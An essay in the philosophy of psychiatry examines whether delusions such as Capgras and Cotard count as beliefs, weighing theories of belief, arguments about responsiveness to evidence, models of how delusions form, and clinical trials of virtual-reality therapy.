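# Delusions and Whether Irrational, Behaviorally Inert States Count as Beliefs

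## What delusions are and what is expected of a belief

A delusion is a conviction that a person holds despite strong evidence against it, that others in their culture usually do not share, and that clinicians diagnose as a symptom. Delusions occur in schizophrenia, dementia, depression and delusional disorder, among other conditions, and some follow brain injury. Psychiatrists normally describe delusions as beliefs, but some philosophers doubt this because patients sometimes assert a delusion sincerely and then reason and behave in ways that fit it poorly.

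In Capgras delusion, a person is convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close, usually a partner or relative. Lucchelli and Spinnler (2007), in *The case of lost Wilma*, described a man who was convinced that his wife had been replaced. He spoke gently to the "double" and seemed pleased to see her. But he once left the house to look for his real wife, and he also urged the double to go with him to the police station to report his wife missing. Not all patients are this gentle. Zigic and Aljukic (2025), in *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression*, described an 84-year-old man who demanded his wife's identity card, threatened to report her to the police, and broke down the door of the bathroom where she had locked herself in.

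Patients with Cotard delusion are convinced that they are dead or have no body. *Attributional style in a case of Cotard delusion* (McKay and Cipolotti, 2007) describes LU, a 24-year-old woman who insisted she had died two weeks earlier, perhaps of flu, and anxiously asked whether the hospital was heaven. She accepted that dead people cannot move or talk, even though she was doing both herself.

Delusions of persecution are far more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) reproduces a first-person account by a former patient named Payne, who became certain that aliens had taken over Payne's body, were doing the same to other people, and were conspiring against the world without anyone else being able to detect it. This case puzzles philosophers less than that of the Capgras husband, because persecutory delusions like Payne's often frighten people, change what they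 do, and support other things they think.

If a man says a stranger has taken his wife's place, we would expect him to fear for his wife and to wonder how the stranger knows every detail of the marriage. When he does neither, it is unclear what state of mind he is reporting. Doxasticism is the view that delusions are beliefs, and anti-doxasticism is the view that many or all of them are not. If delusions are beliefs, a therapist can sensibly discuss the evidence with a patient, as in the cognitive behavioural therapy that Feyaerts (2021) connects with the false-belief view in *Delusions beyond Beliefs*. Argument would make little sense if delusions were more like perceptual illusions. Whether delusions are beliefs also bears on whether patients can consent to treatment and be held responsible for what they do, as López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro point out in *What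 are delusions?* (2024).

### The diagnostic definition

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) describes delusions twice. Its glossary defines a delusion as a false belief that is based on a mistaken inference about external reality, and that the person keeps even though almost everyone else disagrees and there is obvious, incontrovertible proof against it. The definition exempts beliefs ordinarily accepted in the person's culture or subculture, such as an article of religious faith. A value judgement counts as a delusion only if it is extreme enough to defy credibility. The chapter on psychotic disorders in the fifth edition (2013) defines delusions more loosely, as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence, and no longer mentions falsehood.

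The change addresses one of several complaints that the psychologist Max Coltheart collected in 2007. A delusion can be true. For example, a man may have no good reason to think his wife is unfaithful, hold to the idea despite all argument, and happen to be right. Some delusions are also not about external reality, as when patients say that they have no bodily organs or that someone else has put thoughts into their minds. Coltheart also asked whether every delusion comes from an inference and whether delusions have to be beliefs.

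The demand for incontrovertible proof is also awkward because some delusions are impossible to refute in practice, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes in its entry on delusions. Payne's undetectable conspiracy looks like one of them. Critics object that the cultural exemption has no theoretical basis and rules out group delusions by definition. The exemption also leaves open whether a shared religious conviction differs from a delusion as a state of mind or only in how many people hold it.

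The definition can still be useful in a clinic, because clinicians can use it to identify patients by what they say and do, without reference to the mechanism behind it. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers took this approach in 1913, when he proposed subjective certainty, resistance to correction and impossible content as rough guides, but he thought it superficial to equate delusion with incorrigible false belief. The DSM's use of the word "belief" shows how psychiatrists talk, which is not evidence that they are right to talk that way.

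### Kinds of delusion

Monothematic delusions concern a single topic. For example, a patient who takes his reflection for a stranger may report nothing else unusual. Polythematic delusions cover several topics, which are often linked, as when a person who feels persecuted also feels that an outside force controls his movements.

Delusions also differ in how much they affect a person's other thoughts and conduct. Circumscribed delusions have few such effects, as when a man says that an impostor has replaced his wife but shows no worry about her and does not go to look for her. Elaborated delusions have many, and a woman with Capgras may come to suspect that her husband's impersonator is waiting for a chance to hurt her. Monothematic delusions tend to be circumscribed and polythematic ones elaborated, though both patterns have exceptions.

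These distinctions matter because anti-doxasticists have drawn most of their examples from monothematic, circumscribed delusions, such as Capgras, Cotard and the belief that one's reflection is a stranger. Even these delusions are less isolated than the philosophical literature suggests. Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, found 34 clear cases of Capgras in the records of a London mental health service, and 25 of those patients had other delusions as well. An earlier search of South London records found 84 cases and a similar pattern. Mme M., Joseph Capgras's original patient, thought that impostors had replaced her family, the residents of Paris and the whole world. *The syndrome of Capgras* (2008) criticizes later authors for separating this one delusion from a complex illness and drawing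 poor conclusions from it.

It is hard to say how common the pure cases are among patients in general. Pappa, Baah and colleagues (2025), in *Delusional Themes are More Varied Than Previously Assumed*, pooled 155 studies of people with psychosis and found persecutory delusions in about 57 per cent of patients. From the studies that recorded it, they estimated that 44 per cent had monothematic delusions and 37 per cent polythematic ones, but the margins of error are wide (23 to 65 per cent for the monothematic figure), and they excluded psychosis with an organic cause, such as brain damage. A single persecutory theme may also count as monothematic on a rating scale even if it is nothing like Capgras. An argument that works for a placid Capgras patient therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the majority, whose delusions are persecutory.

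### Theories of belief

Whether delusions are beliefs depends partly on what a belief is. Most philosophers would accept that people form and revise beliefs based on evidence, and that beliefs combine with desires to make people act. But they disagree about how strictly to require these two features and about what explains them.

Interpretivists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a person has a belief if others understand that person best as a roughly rational agent who has it. For example, when a woman walks to the kitchen, her partner explains this by her wish to eat and her belief that there is food in the fridge, because together they make the walk reasonable. Nobody is perfectly rational, so an interpreter has to tolerate some lapses, which Dennett compared to noise around a pattern. With too many lapses, the pattern disappears. Davidson explained self-deception, one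 kind of breakdown in rationality, by dividing the mind into parts that are each coherent on their own. Noordhof, in *Delusion and Doxasticism*, thinks this could work for a stroke patient who wants to be well and denies being paralysed, but that it doesn't naturally fit Capgras or Cotard, where the content is distressing and the patient has no obvious wish for it to be true.

Functionalists identify a mental state by its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Someone hears the cat meowing by its bowl, comes to believe that the cat is hungry, infers that nobody has fed it, and goes to find the cat food. The belief that the cat is hungry is whatever state has those causes and effects. Driving action is not enough by itself to make a state a belief, since a child pretending to be an elephant will act on the pretence and "spray" a playmate through an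 imaginary trunk. Noordhof answers that pretence, unlike belief, stops influencing action when the game ends. On this view, beliefs are the states that move people to act across the widest range of contexts, although distraction or high stakes can sometimes block the effect.

Dispositionalism is a closely related view. Its best-known defender in this debate, Eric Schwitzgebel, compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an introvert consists in having certain tendencies, such as avoiding parties and enjoying time alone. Believing something likewise consists in being disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of that belief, and no further hidden fact is needed. A person who sincerely says that all races are equal but reacts to people with prejudice has only some of these dispositions, and for Schwitzgebel there may be no clear answer to whether that person "really" believes in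 equality. Doxasticists can use the same comparison, because an introvert who becomes talkative after three drinks is still an introvert. Porcher (2015), in *Can Dispositionalism about Belief Vindicate Doxasticism about Delusion?*, examines attempts to defend doxasticism on this basis.

On a fourth view, a belief is a stored representation that the mind uses in a certain way. Philosophers often describe such a representation as being in a "belief box". Noordhof argues that this view doesn't settle whether delusions are beliefs. Being in the box just means having the right effects on reasoning and behaviour, so deciding which box the Capgras husband's sentence "my wife is an impostor" is in raises the same doubts as deciding whether he believes it.

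### Two arguments against doxasticism

López-Silva and colleagues distinguish two arguments that earlier writers had often run together. The rationality-constraint argument starts from interpretivism:

1. A state is a belief only if it meets certain standards of rationality: it has content that can be true or false, it responds to evidence, it fits with the person's other mental states, and it guides action.
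2. Many delusions fail one or more of these standards.
3. So many delusions are not beliefs.

Whether delusions are excluded as beliefs depends on how many of the four standards a belief must meet. López-Silva and colleagues write "at least some", but on that reading a persecutory delusion that is unresponsive to all evidence but dominates a person's conduct could still qualify, so the second premise would have to establish much more widespread failure. If a belief must meet all four, one failure is enough to exclude a delusion, along with a great many ordinary opinions.

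The typical-causal-role argument starts from functionalism or dispositionalism:

1. A state is a belief only if it plays the functional role of a belief.
2. Many delusions do not play that role.
3. So many delusions are not beliefs.

Miyazono and Bortolotti (*The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions*, 2014) regard the argument from causal role as the main argument against counting delusions as beliefs. They take the causal role of belief to include some sensitivity to evidence, some coherence with other beliefs, guidance of action, and fitting emotions. These requirements overlap heavily with the standards of rationality, but the argument from causal role and the argument from irrationality can lead to different conclusions. Resistance to evidence is plainly irrational, for example, but on Noordhof's version of functionalism it does not count against a state being a belief,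 because a conviction that survives every objection and still guides action is, if anything, unusually stable.

In both arguments, the first premise is a conceptual claim about what any belief must do, and the second is an empirical claim about what patients' delusions do. A doxasticist can dispute either premise. Miyazono and Bortolotti dispute the empirical one, replying that the failures do not all occur together. For example, some Capgras patients whose minds no evidence will change have attacked the supposed impostor. Miyazono and Bortolotti add that a patient may believe a delusion and still not act on it, because schizophrenia often impairs motivation.

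Objections to the conceptual premise usually begin with ordinary irrationality. People hold superstitions and prejudices against the evidence, and hypocrites do not act as they profess, yet few people conclude that none of these states are beliefs. Lisa Bortolotti therefore proposes more relaxed standards for delusions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the risk that a notion of belief with very loose criteria stops being useful.

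Miyazono and Bortolotti also offer the more radical reply that a belief without its usual effects might still exist but be hard to detect, just as a room still has a temperature when its thermometer is broken. They support this with a theory that defines belief by its biological function. A kidney that fails to filter blood is still a kidney, because natural selection shaped kidneys to filter it, and a delusion could likewise be a malfunctioning belief. The comparison will not persuade a dispositionalist, who holds that a belief has no inner nature apart from its effects. Miyazono and Bortolotti themselves treat it as an open empirical question whether delusions come from, and feed into, the same mechanisms as ordinary beliefs.

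### The tests

Five tests of whether a delusion is a belief come out of these arguments:

- Content. The patient's words must express something that could be true or false. The psychiatrist Germán Berrios denied that they do and called delusional statements "empty speech acts".
- Response to evidence. A belief should weaken when its holder meets good evidence against it. On a weaker version of the test, it is enough that it could.
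- Integration, the degree to which a state connects with and is consistent with the person's other beliefs. LU's views about the dead are a problem here. Emotional reactions belong under this heading as well, such as a husband's missing alarm about his missing wife.
- Guidance of action. Together with the person's desires, a belief should lead to appropriate behaviour, and not just in one special setting. Patients who seem to live by the delusion and by ordinary reality side by side, which the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler called double bookkeeping, raise the hardest questions on this test.
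- Sincere assertion. People do not normally insist on what they merely imagine, so a sincere statement is a first reason to credit someone with a belief. Delusions generally do well here. One patient, when an interviewer asked whether he really believed what he was reporting, replied: "Of course! I'm not inventing it!" But people can be wrong about their own states of mind, and some anti-doxasticists hold that patients with delusions are wrong in exactly this way.

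## Do delusions respond to evidence?

Psychiatrists identify delusions largely by their resistance to evidence, and critics of doxasticism use that resistance in a narrower form of the rationality-constraint argument. The argument, as Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015) set it out in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, is that beliefs must respond to evidence, delusions do not, and so delusions are not beliefs. They illustrate this resistance with a woman who had erotomania, the delusion that another person, usually a stranger, is in love with the patient. The man she believed loved her told her on the phone that he did not, but she still thought he meant to propose. Another patient was convinced that his own hand belonged to his doctor. When the doctor asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands, the patient replied that a hand is the end of an arm, so a man with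 three arms must have three hands.

Some doxasticists, including Bortolotti, argue that because delusions are beliefs and do not respond to evidence, a belief need not respond to evidence. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, rejects the premise these doxasticists share with their opponents, that delusions do not respond to evidence.

### Flores's reply

Flores distinguishes resisting evidence from being unable to respond to it. Someone who can run ten kilometres in under 40 minutes will not manage it when injured or exhausted, but still has the ability. Similarly, a person has the capacity to respond to evidence about a claim if they would change their mind reasonably without the psychological obstacles that Flores calls masks. If belief requires only this capacity, and people with delusions have it, their failure to change their minds does not show that they lack the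 belief.

Flores makes the task harder in one respect by counting only facts as evidence, not how things merely seem to the patient. Nobody doubts that a Capgras patient reacts to the feeling that his wife is unfamiliar, but reacting to a misleading feeling does not connect him to the reality other people share.

Some of the signs Flores cites come from how patients deal with objections. J.K., a woman who said she was dead, agreed that she could feel her heart beating and that her interviewers would not feel theirs if they were dead, and concluded that her own case was unique. A Capgras patient who claimed to have two families called the story "unbelievable" and admitted that it would be very hard to accept from anyone else. Both patients could tell what the evidence supported. Flores infers that they could probably also respond to it properly, because judging a response and producing one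 draw on the same skill. That inference is open to doubt, because in a visual illusion a person can measure two lines, know that they are equal, and still see one as longer.

Avoiding evidence is a better sign that delusions respond to it, since people have little reason to avoid evidence that could not change their minds. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who had Cotard delusion, avoided proof that she was alive because it "pointed to my insanity". Robert Chapman, who recovered from grandiose and paranoid delusions, had been afraid to check his ideas against reality in case they collapsed. The philosopher Andy Egan suggested to Flores that patients may instead be avoiding the discovery that evidence does not change their minds. Flores thinks this assumes patients have overly elaborate views about their own minds, although Wang's remark about insanity fits Egan's suggestion fairly well.

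In experiments by the psychologist Todd Woodward and colleagues, people with schizophrenia revised strongly held beliefs less than other people did when they met evidence against them, even on topics unrelated to their delusions. But they did revise their beliefs to some extent, and they responded normally to supporting evidence. In some other tasks they changed their minds too much. This pattern looks more like a bias than an inability to respond to evidence, so it doesn't seem to count against Flores.

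Flores also points to patients who recover. LU, the young woman who thought she had died of flu, became less certain after agreeing that her dead grandmother, unlike her, had been motionless. Her delusion had apparently gone within a week of her first assessment, although Bortolotti and Miyazono's review wrongly presents her as unmoved by evidence. Flores takes LU's recovery as a response to evidence, but she was in hospital and other things could have helped her. A recovered Capgras patient described the reasoning in more detail: Mary could not have suddenly vanished from the room, and "the lady" knew about events from 40 years earlier, so she must have been Mary all along. This account supports Flores better, though people may remember their recovery as more orderly than it was.

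One objection is that Flores has changed the subject, since the original argument was about whether people respond to evidence most of the time. Flores agrees that delusions fail that standard but replies that many cherished political opinions fail it too, so it was never a good test of belief. A more serious difficulty is that a defender of the view can explain any failure to respond as the effect of a mask. To support the view, we need to know what the masks are and whether removing them leads patients to respond to evidence.

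Flores names three kinds of mask: recurring strange experiences, motives for holding on to the delusion, and biases in reasoning. The first kind affected a stroke patient known as HS, who knew that his left side was paralysed but still felt at times that he could get up and walk, and had to tell himself that he could not. A person may also be motivated to keep a delusion because giving it up can mean admitting that something has gone badly wrong with their own mind.

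### How delusions form

Capgras is the best-studied case. A familiar face normally triggers a small bodily response, which researchers detect by measuring the skin's electrical conductance. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2009), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, cite four studies in which Capgras patients responded no more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. They conclude that damage has disconnected the brain's face-recognition system from the autonomic nervous system, which produces the response. The patient therefore sees a woman who looks exactly like his wife, but his body reacts as it would to a stranger, which would make sense if she were an impostor. Coltheart and colleagues think the whole process is unconscious and that the first thing the patient notices is the thought that this woman is not his wife.

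The psychologist Brendan Maher proposed a one-factor theory, in which the strange experience is the only abnormality and patients try to explain it the way scientists and everyone else explain things. Coltheart and colleagues object that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes also lack the normal response to familiar faces but still recognize their relatives. They therefore propose a second factor, an impairment in evaluating beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction*, warns against settling this by definition. If we describe delusions only by how badly they fit the evidence, a two-factor theory can look right before anyone has compared delusions with the way people ordinarily form and keep beliefs.

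On Maher's theory, delusions respond to evidence much as other beliefs do, but the evidence is misleading. The two-factor theory could be a problem for Flores's view, depending on how severe the second impairment is. If patients cannot use new evidence at all, they lack the capacity that Flores attributes to them, but if they use it poorly, the impairment is another mask on that capacity. Woodward's results support the second possibility for schizophrenia, but they may not apply to someone who develops Capgras after a brain injury.

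### A Bayesian example

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. For two competing explanations, it can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be under one explanation than under the other. Suppose a man comes home after a minor stroke and his body does not respond to his wife's face. Before this, he would have put the chance that an impostor was in his kitchen at one in a million. To bring the impostor explanation to even odds, the missing response would have to be about a million times more probable if the woman were an impostor than if she were his wife.

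It is not obvious that the missing response makes an impostor likely. A stranger's face would almost certainly produce no response. But if a wife's face fails to produce one once in a thousand times, perhaps because of illness or injury, the likelihood ratio is only about a thousand, and the probability of an impostor rises to just 0.1 per cent.

Coltheart and colleagues argue that the likelihood ratio can be high enough to make it rational to adopt the impostor explanation, and that the error comes later, when the patient fails to respond to new evidence. The man's friends tell him that the woman is his wife, her ring has his wife's initials in it, and she knows things that only his wife could know. A person with ventromedial damage gives up the impostor explanation in light of this evidence, but a Capgras patient does not. In *Delusional Inference*, McKay places the error earlier, when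 the patient adopts the delusion, and proposes that it comes from a bias towards "explanatory adequacy", meaning that patients give too much weight to how well an idea would explain the experience and too little to how improbable it was to begin with.

The table below illustrates both proposals with made-up numbers. In it, the later evidence from the friends, the ring and the shared memories is a thousand times more probable if the woman is the wife than if she isn't. The numbers for McKay's proposal assume an extreme version of the bias, in which the patient ignores the starting odds completely.

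| Reasoner | Starting odds of an impostor | Likelihood ratio for the missing response | Probability of an impostor after the missing response | Probability after the later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, with a modest likelihood ratio | 1 to a million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Ventromedial patient (Coltheart and colleagues) | 1 to a million | 10 million | 91% | 1% |
| Capgras patient (Coltheart and colleagues) | 1 to a million | 10 million | 91% | 91%, because the patient does not use the evidence |
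| Capgras patient (McKay) | treated as even | 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

Coltheart and colleagues' account has a problem with timing. A patient who could not revise his beliefs should also have kept his old belief that the woman was his wife, so the impairment would have to begin after he adopted the delusion or affect only later revisions. The account also implies that ventromedial patients believe in an impostor for a while before correcting themselves. Coltheart and colleagues cite a personal communication from the neuropsychologist Daniel Tranel that these patients identify their relatives correctly, which does not suggest any such period.

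McKay's proposal avoids both problems, but the last row of the table shows that ignoring the starting odds may not be enough to sustain a delusion. Good evidence that the woman is his wife brings the patient back to even odds. The response is missing again each time he looks at her, which could raise the odds that she is not his wife, but a careful reasoner would not count the same fault as new evidence every time.

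McKay assumes that delusions are beliefs, as do Coltheart and colleagues, so an anti-doxasticist need not accept their models as evidence for doxasticism. But the models show how a person could arrive at a delusion by trying to explain something and still be very hard to argue out of it.

Prediction-error theories offer another explanation of both stages. On these theories, as Parrott (2019) describes them in *Delusional predictions and explanations*, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses any mismatch, or prediction error, to correct its picture of the world. A delusion explains mismatches that would otherwise make no sense. In Capgras, the brain predicts a response to the wife's face, the response does not come, and the idea that she is an impostor explains the mismatch.

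It is less clear why a brain that so readily adopts a strange idea does not then give it up. Corlett, Krystal and colleagues (2009), in *Why Do Delusions Persist?*, propose that faulty error signals keep bringing the delusion back to mind without disproving it, and that each reminder strengthens it. Other theorists suggest that the delusion becomes a strong expectation that shapes how the patient perceives new events. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, found 74 models that touch on why delusions last, but only two that focus on the question. Many of the models include relief as a factor. An explanation, even a frightening one, can feel better than none, and this rewards the patient for keeping it.

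### How fixed delusions are

In a 2026 review, *On the fixed nature of delusions*, Chapman, Corlett and colleagues distinguish several things "fixed" can mean. These are, roughly, conviction (how sure a person is), incorrigibility (whether counterevidence can change their mind), persistence (how long the delusion lasts) and stability (how much it varies in the meantime). One patient may be completely certain today and recover next month, while another may hold a milder suspicion for years whatever anyone says. The argument against doxasticism depends on incorrigibility, so neither high conviction nor a long illness is enough to support it.

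Conviction in a delusion often changes without planned treatment. Flores cites a study of people with schizophrenia in which their conviction rose and fell within a day and tended to be lower when they were with other people. Companions may provide counterevidence, as Flores suggests, but they may also provide comfort or distraction. Delusions also tend to end eventually, except in patients with degenerative brain disease. Neither fact shows that evidence caused the change, since moods can also improve in company and pass with time.

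### Trials that try to change conviction

Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps the patient examine and test troubling thoughts, is a more direct check. Flores argues that when it works, the best explanation is that the patient has responded to evidence. But the average benefit is small. In *Virtual-reality cognitive behavior therapy versus cognitive behavior therapy for paranoid ideation*, van der Stouwe, Geraets and colleagues (2025) cite a meta-analysis that found an effect on paranoid delusions of 0.27 standard deviations compared with usual treatment.

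*Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* (Freeman, Bradley and colleagues, 2016) examined one reason persecutory delusions may last. Almost all patients with these delusions take precautions, such as avoiding eye contact or keeping their distance from people. When nothing bad happens, they can credit the precautions. The researchers put 30 patients in a virtual underground train and a virtual lift, in short sessions with more and more computer-generated people. They encouraged half the patients to keep up their precautions and the other half to drop them, for example by standing toe to toe with a virtual passenger.

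Average conviction fell from 79.8 to 46.5 per cent in the patients told to drop their precautions, and from 78.5 to 67.6 per cent in the others. Adjusted for starting levels, the difference was 22 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 41), a large effect of 1.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The first group also found a real outing, such as a walk to the local shop, less distressing afterwards.

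This is roughly what we would expect if the patients were weighing evidence. Both groups met virtual strangers who did them no harm. For a patient who looks away and stays near the exit, this is weak evidence of safety, because coming to no harm is fairly likely even if strangers are dangerous. It is stronger evidence for a patient who has taken no precautions. But virtual strangers cannot hurt anyone, so it is unclear how much the patients could have learned from them about real people. The patients and researchers also knew who was in which group, the patients told to drop their precautions were told that doing so would make them more confident, and the patients gave their final ratings on the same day.

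A larger trial did not find the same advantage. *Automated virtual reality cognitive therapy versus virtual reality mental relaxation therapy* (Freeman, Lister and colleagues, 2023) reports the THRIVE trial of 80 patients whose persecutory delusions had lasted at least three months. One group had four half-hour sessions in a virtual shopping centre, where a virtual coach encouraged them to drop their precautions and learn that they were safe. The other group did relaxation exercises in places such as a virtual beach or forest, with no other people around. The assessors did not know which treatment each patient had received.

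After four weeks, average conviction had fallen from 78.1 to 52.1 per cent with cognitive therapy and from 79.0 to 56.6 per cent with relaxation. The adjusted difference was about 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 13 points in favour of cognitive therapy to 8 points in favour of relaxation. Conviction in both groups was still close to these levels at 24 weeks. The trial had no untreated group, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the passage of time, usual care or the patients' hopes for the treatment.

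A virtual beach offers no evidence about whether strangers are dangerous, so after THRIVE it is hard to treat a fall in conviction as proof that a patient has responded to evidence. Flores could reply that anxiety was masking the patients' capacity to respond, and that once they were calmer they could learn from harmless everyday encounters. The therapists did encourage the relaxation group to practise outside in situations that made them anxious, and both groups came to feel safer and took fewer precautions. But the results would look the same if relaxation had lowered conviction without the patients weighing any evidence.

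Newer trials have mostly compared two forms of cognitive behavioural therapy. Van der Stouwe and colleagues assigned 98 patients in the Netherlands and Belgium to up to 16 sessions, either with virtual reality or in the standard form. All had a psychotic disorder and paranoid thoughts, which need not amount to delusions. The patients rated their paranoia on their phones ten times a day for a week. Paranoia fell across the two groups combined (effect size 0.65), and it fell more with virtual reality (effect size 0.62 for the difference). This advantage was no longer statistically significant three months later, and it was not found on the other measures of paranoia. Only 56 patients provided enough phone ratings after treatment, and 37.5 per cent of the virtual-reality group did not complete the therapy, against 24 per cent of the standard group.

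Jeppesen, Vernal and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual reality-based versus standard cognitive behavioral therapy for paranoia*, report a Danish trial with 254 patients that found practically no difference between the two therapies. The effect size on thoughts of persecution was 0.04 at the end of treatment. They also cite an overview of earlier research in which the benefits of cognitive behavioral therapy over usual treatment had disappeared after six to twelve months. The trial cannot show whether any improvement came from evidence or from reduced anxiety, because both therapies include testing fears and learning to cope with them.

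In an earlier Dutch trial that compared virtual-reality therapy with a waiting list, taking fewer precautions accounted for 34 per cent of the change in paranoid thinking, according to the review *Biosensor-Integrated Virtual Reality for Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Psychosis*. Dropping precautions exposes people to better evidence, but it may also make them less anxious because they stop constantly watching for danger.

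Researchers have also measured how patients learn. Sheffield, Hall and colleagues (2026), whose study Elsevier summarized in *Research Points to New Therapies to Lessen the Severity of Delusions*, followed 75 patients for six months after an acute psychotic episode. The patients did a learning task six times, in which the better choice changed without warning. The researchers used these choices to estimate how unpredictable each patient expected the world to be. These expectations became less extreme as delusions eased, and they were not associated with worry or depression. This suggests that delusions are connected with how people learn from events, not only with how anxious they are, although practice at the task may explain part of the change.

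To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep patients equally calm and vary only how much they could learn from a situation. The 2016 experiment came closest, because both groups entered the same virtual scenes. But the group whose conviction fell more also became less distressed about their delusions, so the effects of evidence and of reduced anxiety are hard to tell apart.

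## Do delusions have clear content and fit with a person's other beliefs?

Philosophers usually take the content of a delusion directly from the patient's words, such as "my wife is an impostor" in Capgras or "I am dead" in Cotard. *Delusions and Everyday Life* describes this as an assumption behind much of the literature. The assumption matters to the debate about belief because nobody can believe a sentence that has no meaning, and a person who uses words in a private sense may believe something quite different from what listeners suppose.

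### Are delusional reports empty?

Germán Berrios took the most extreme position in *Delusions as "Wrong Beliefs"* (1991), his history of the idea that delusions are mistaken beliefs. In a passage that Thornton quotes in *Why the idea of framework propositions cannot contribute to an understanding of delusions*, Berrios calls delusions "empty speech acts" that refer to neither the world nor the self. He says their apparent content is a random fragment of information picked up when the delusion formed. On this view, a man who says that his neighbours are poisoning him makes no claim about anything, so he is not mistaken about his neighbours.

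According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berrios also argued that patients do not regard the delusion as the most probable explanation of their experience. Even if that is true, it is only a reason to doubt that they believe the delusion, not that it has content. A detective can propose a theory she thinks improbable, and other people can still understand it.

Thornton replies that Berrios's claim does not fit the clinical facts, since at least some delusions have rational connections to what patients do, think and say. LU, for example, thought that flu might have killed her and wondered whether the hospital was heaven. If her statement that she was dead had been a random fragment, she would have had no reason to worry about what followed from it. Delusions also often concern persecution, which would be surprising if they were random fragments.

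Thornton thinks the content of some delusions is hard to determine. One example, which Thornton knows only from an anecdote, is a patient who says there is a nuclear power station inside him but has ordinary beliefs about the sizes of power stations and people. To believe what he says, he would have to think that power stations are tiny or that he is enormous, and he thinks neither. But we can see this conflict only because we understand his sentence. The example therefore gives us a reason to doubt that he believes what he says, but no reason to think his words are meaningless.

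### What a patient means by "dead"

Ohlhorst's *Rationalism* explains a subtler worry that the philosopher John Campbell raised in 2001. Campbell starts from the idea that we can credit people with beliefs only if we treat them as rational. A woman who says "I am dead" while breathing and talking seems irrational, so a charitable listener should suspect that she means something different by "dead" than other people do. Being dead normally implies having stopped breathing, and if she does not accept this, the word has a different role in her thinking.

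To explain how this could happen, Campbell borrows an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. People rely on some convictions, such as that the world has existed for a long time, whenever they check anything else. Wittgenstein compared these convictions to hinges, which must stay fixed for a door to turn. Campbell suggests that "I am dead" has become a hinge for the patient. She would then sooner give up the ordinary certainty that dead people do not breathe than the delusion, and the meaning of her words would shift as a result.

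Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie replied in 2004 that the content of delusions seems quite clear. If a Capgras patient does not believe that an impostor has replaced his wife, it is hard to say what he does believe. They also pointed out that patients often recognize how absurd their story would sound coming from someone else, which would be odd if the delusion were one of their basic certainties.

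The case of LU, who believed she was dead, supports the view that delusions can have clear content. Comparing herself with her dead grandmother made her less sure that she was dead. If LU had meant something different by "dead" when she applied it to herself, the comparison should not have affected her.

Ohlhorst defends a weaker version of Campbell's view, in which the meaning changes only when patients talk about themselves. J.K. took herself to be a unique exception among the dead, which seems to fit this view, but making an exception to a rule is different from changing the meaning of a word. Someone who learns that the platypus lays eggs revises a rule about mammals but still means the same thing by "mammal". J.K. may likewise have used "dead" in the usual sense and had a very strange view of herself.

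In *Dead certainty in the Cotard delusion*, Roe (2005) observes that "I am dead" and "I can feel my heart beating" contradict each other only if the patient also accepts that nothing with signs of life can be dead. Roe was not sure that clinicians had taken patients through these steps. Roe suggests that many patients who say they are dead are describing how they feel. People with severe depression may first say that they feel unreal or disembodied, and only later that they are dead. This would explain why their heartbeat seems irrelevant to them and why they are so certain, since nobody needs evidence that they are in pain.

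But LU's statement raised the question, for her, of which illness was fatal, and a description of a feeling does not raise that question. Roe also mentions a woman who persuaded her family to buy her a coffin. To account for patients who act on the delusion, Roe proposes that an intense experience can absorb them so completely that they stop distinguishing how things seem from how they are. If so, these patients are making a claim about the world after all.

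### Emotion, the body and metaphor

According to López-Silva and colleagues, the psychologist Louis Sass also holds that delusional statements have content but that we should not take them literally. A recent study in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, *Delusion as embodied emotion* (Ritunnano, Littlemore and colleagues, 2026), gives this idea some support. The researchers interviewed ten adults in the UK who were receiving care after a first episode of psychosis, six of whom still had delusions. Over 33 sessions, they collected life stories, asked how the world had seemed during psychosis, and combined the answers with clinical records.

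Many of the delusions resembled emotions from earlier in the person's life. Adam had been severely bullied at school and had wanted to hurt the bullies. Years later he would suddenly feel hot, sweaty and angry for no reason he could find, and he thought that messages through the television were sending him on a "bad mission". During a period of euphoria, Isla felt she could do anything and thought she was a god.

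Ritunnano and colleagues explain such ideas mainly by metonymy, in which one thing stands for something closely associated with it, as when physical warmth stands for affection. For Isla, "being a god" expressed a feeling of unlimited power. In *Psychosis patients 'living in metaphor'*, a University of Birmingham press release about the study, the linguist Littlemore went further, saying that people with psychotic delusions "really are living in metaphor" and that someone who feels happy enough to touch the sky could come to think they can fly.

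Adam's and Isla's delusions do not look like random fragments, which is enough to cast doubt on a sweeping claim like Berrios's. But ten interviews cannot show how common such connections are, and the participants were mostly white women who had to manage long interviews in English. The study had no comparison group of people who had gone through similar bullying without developing delusions, so it cannot show that shame or anger caused the delusions. The researchers also assumed from the start that metaphor and metonymy pervade ordinary thought, and they looked for meanings that participants were not aware of. All ten people had at least three delusional themes, so the results may not apply to someone whose only delusion is Capgras or Cotard.

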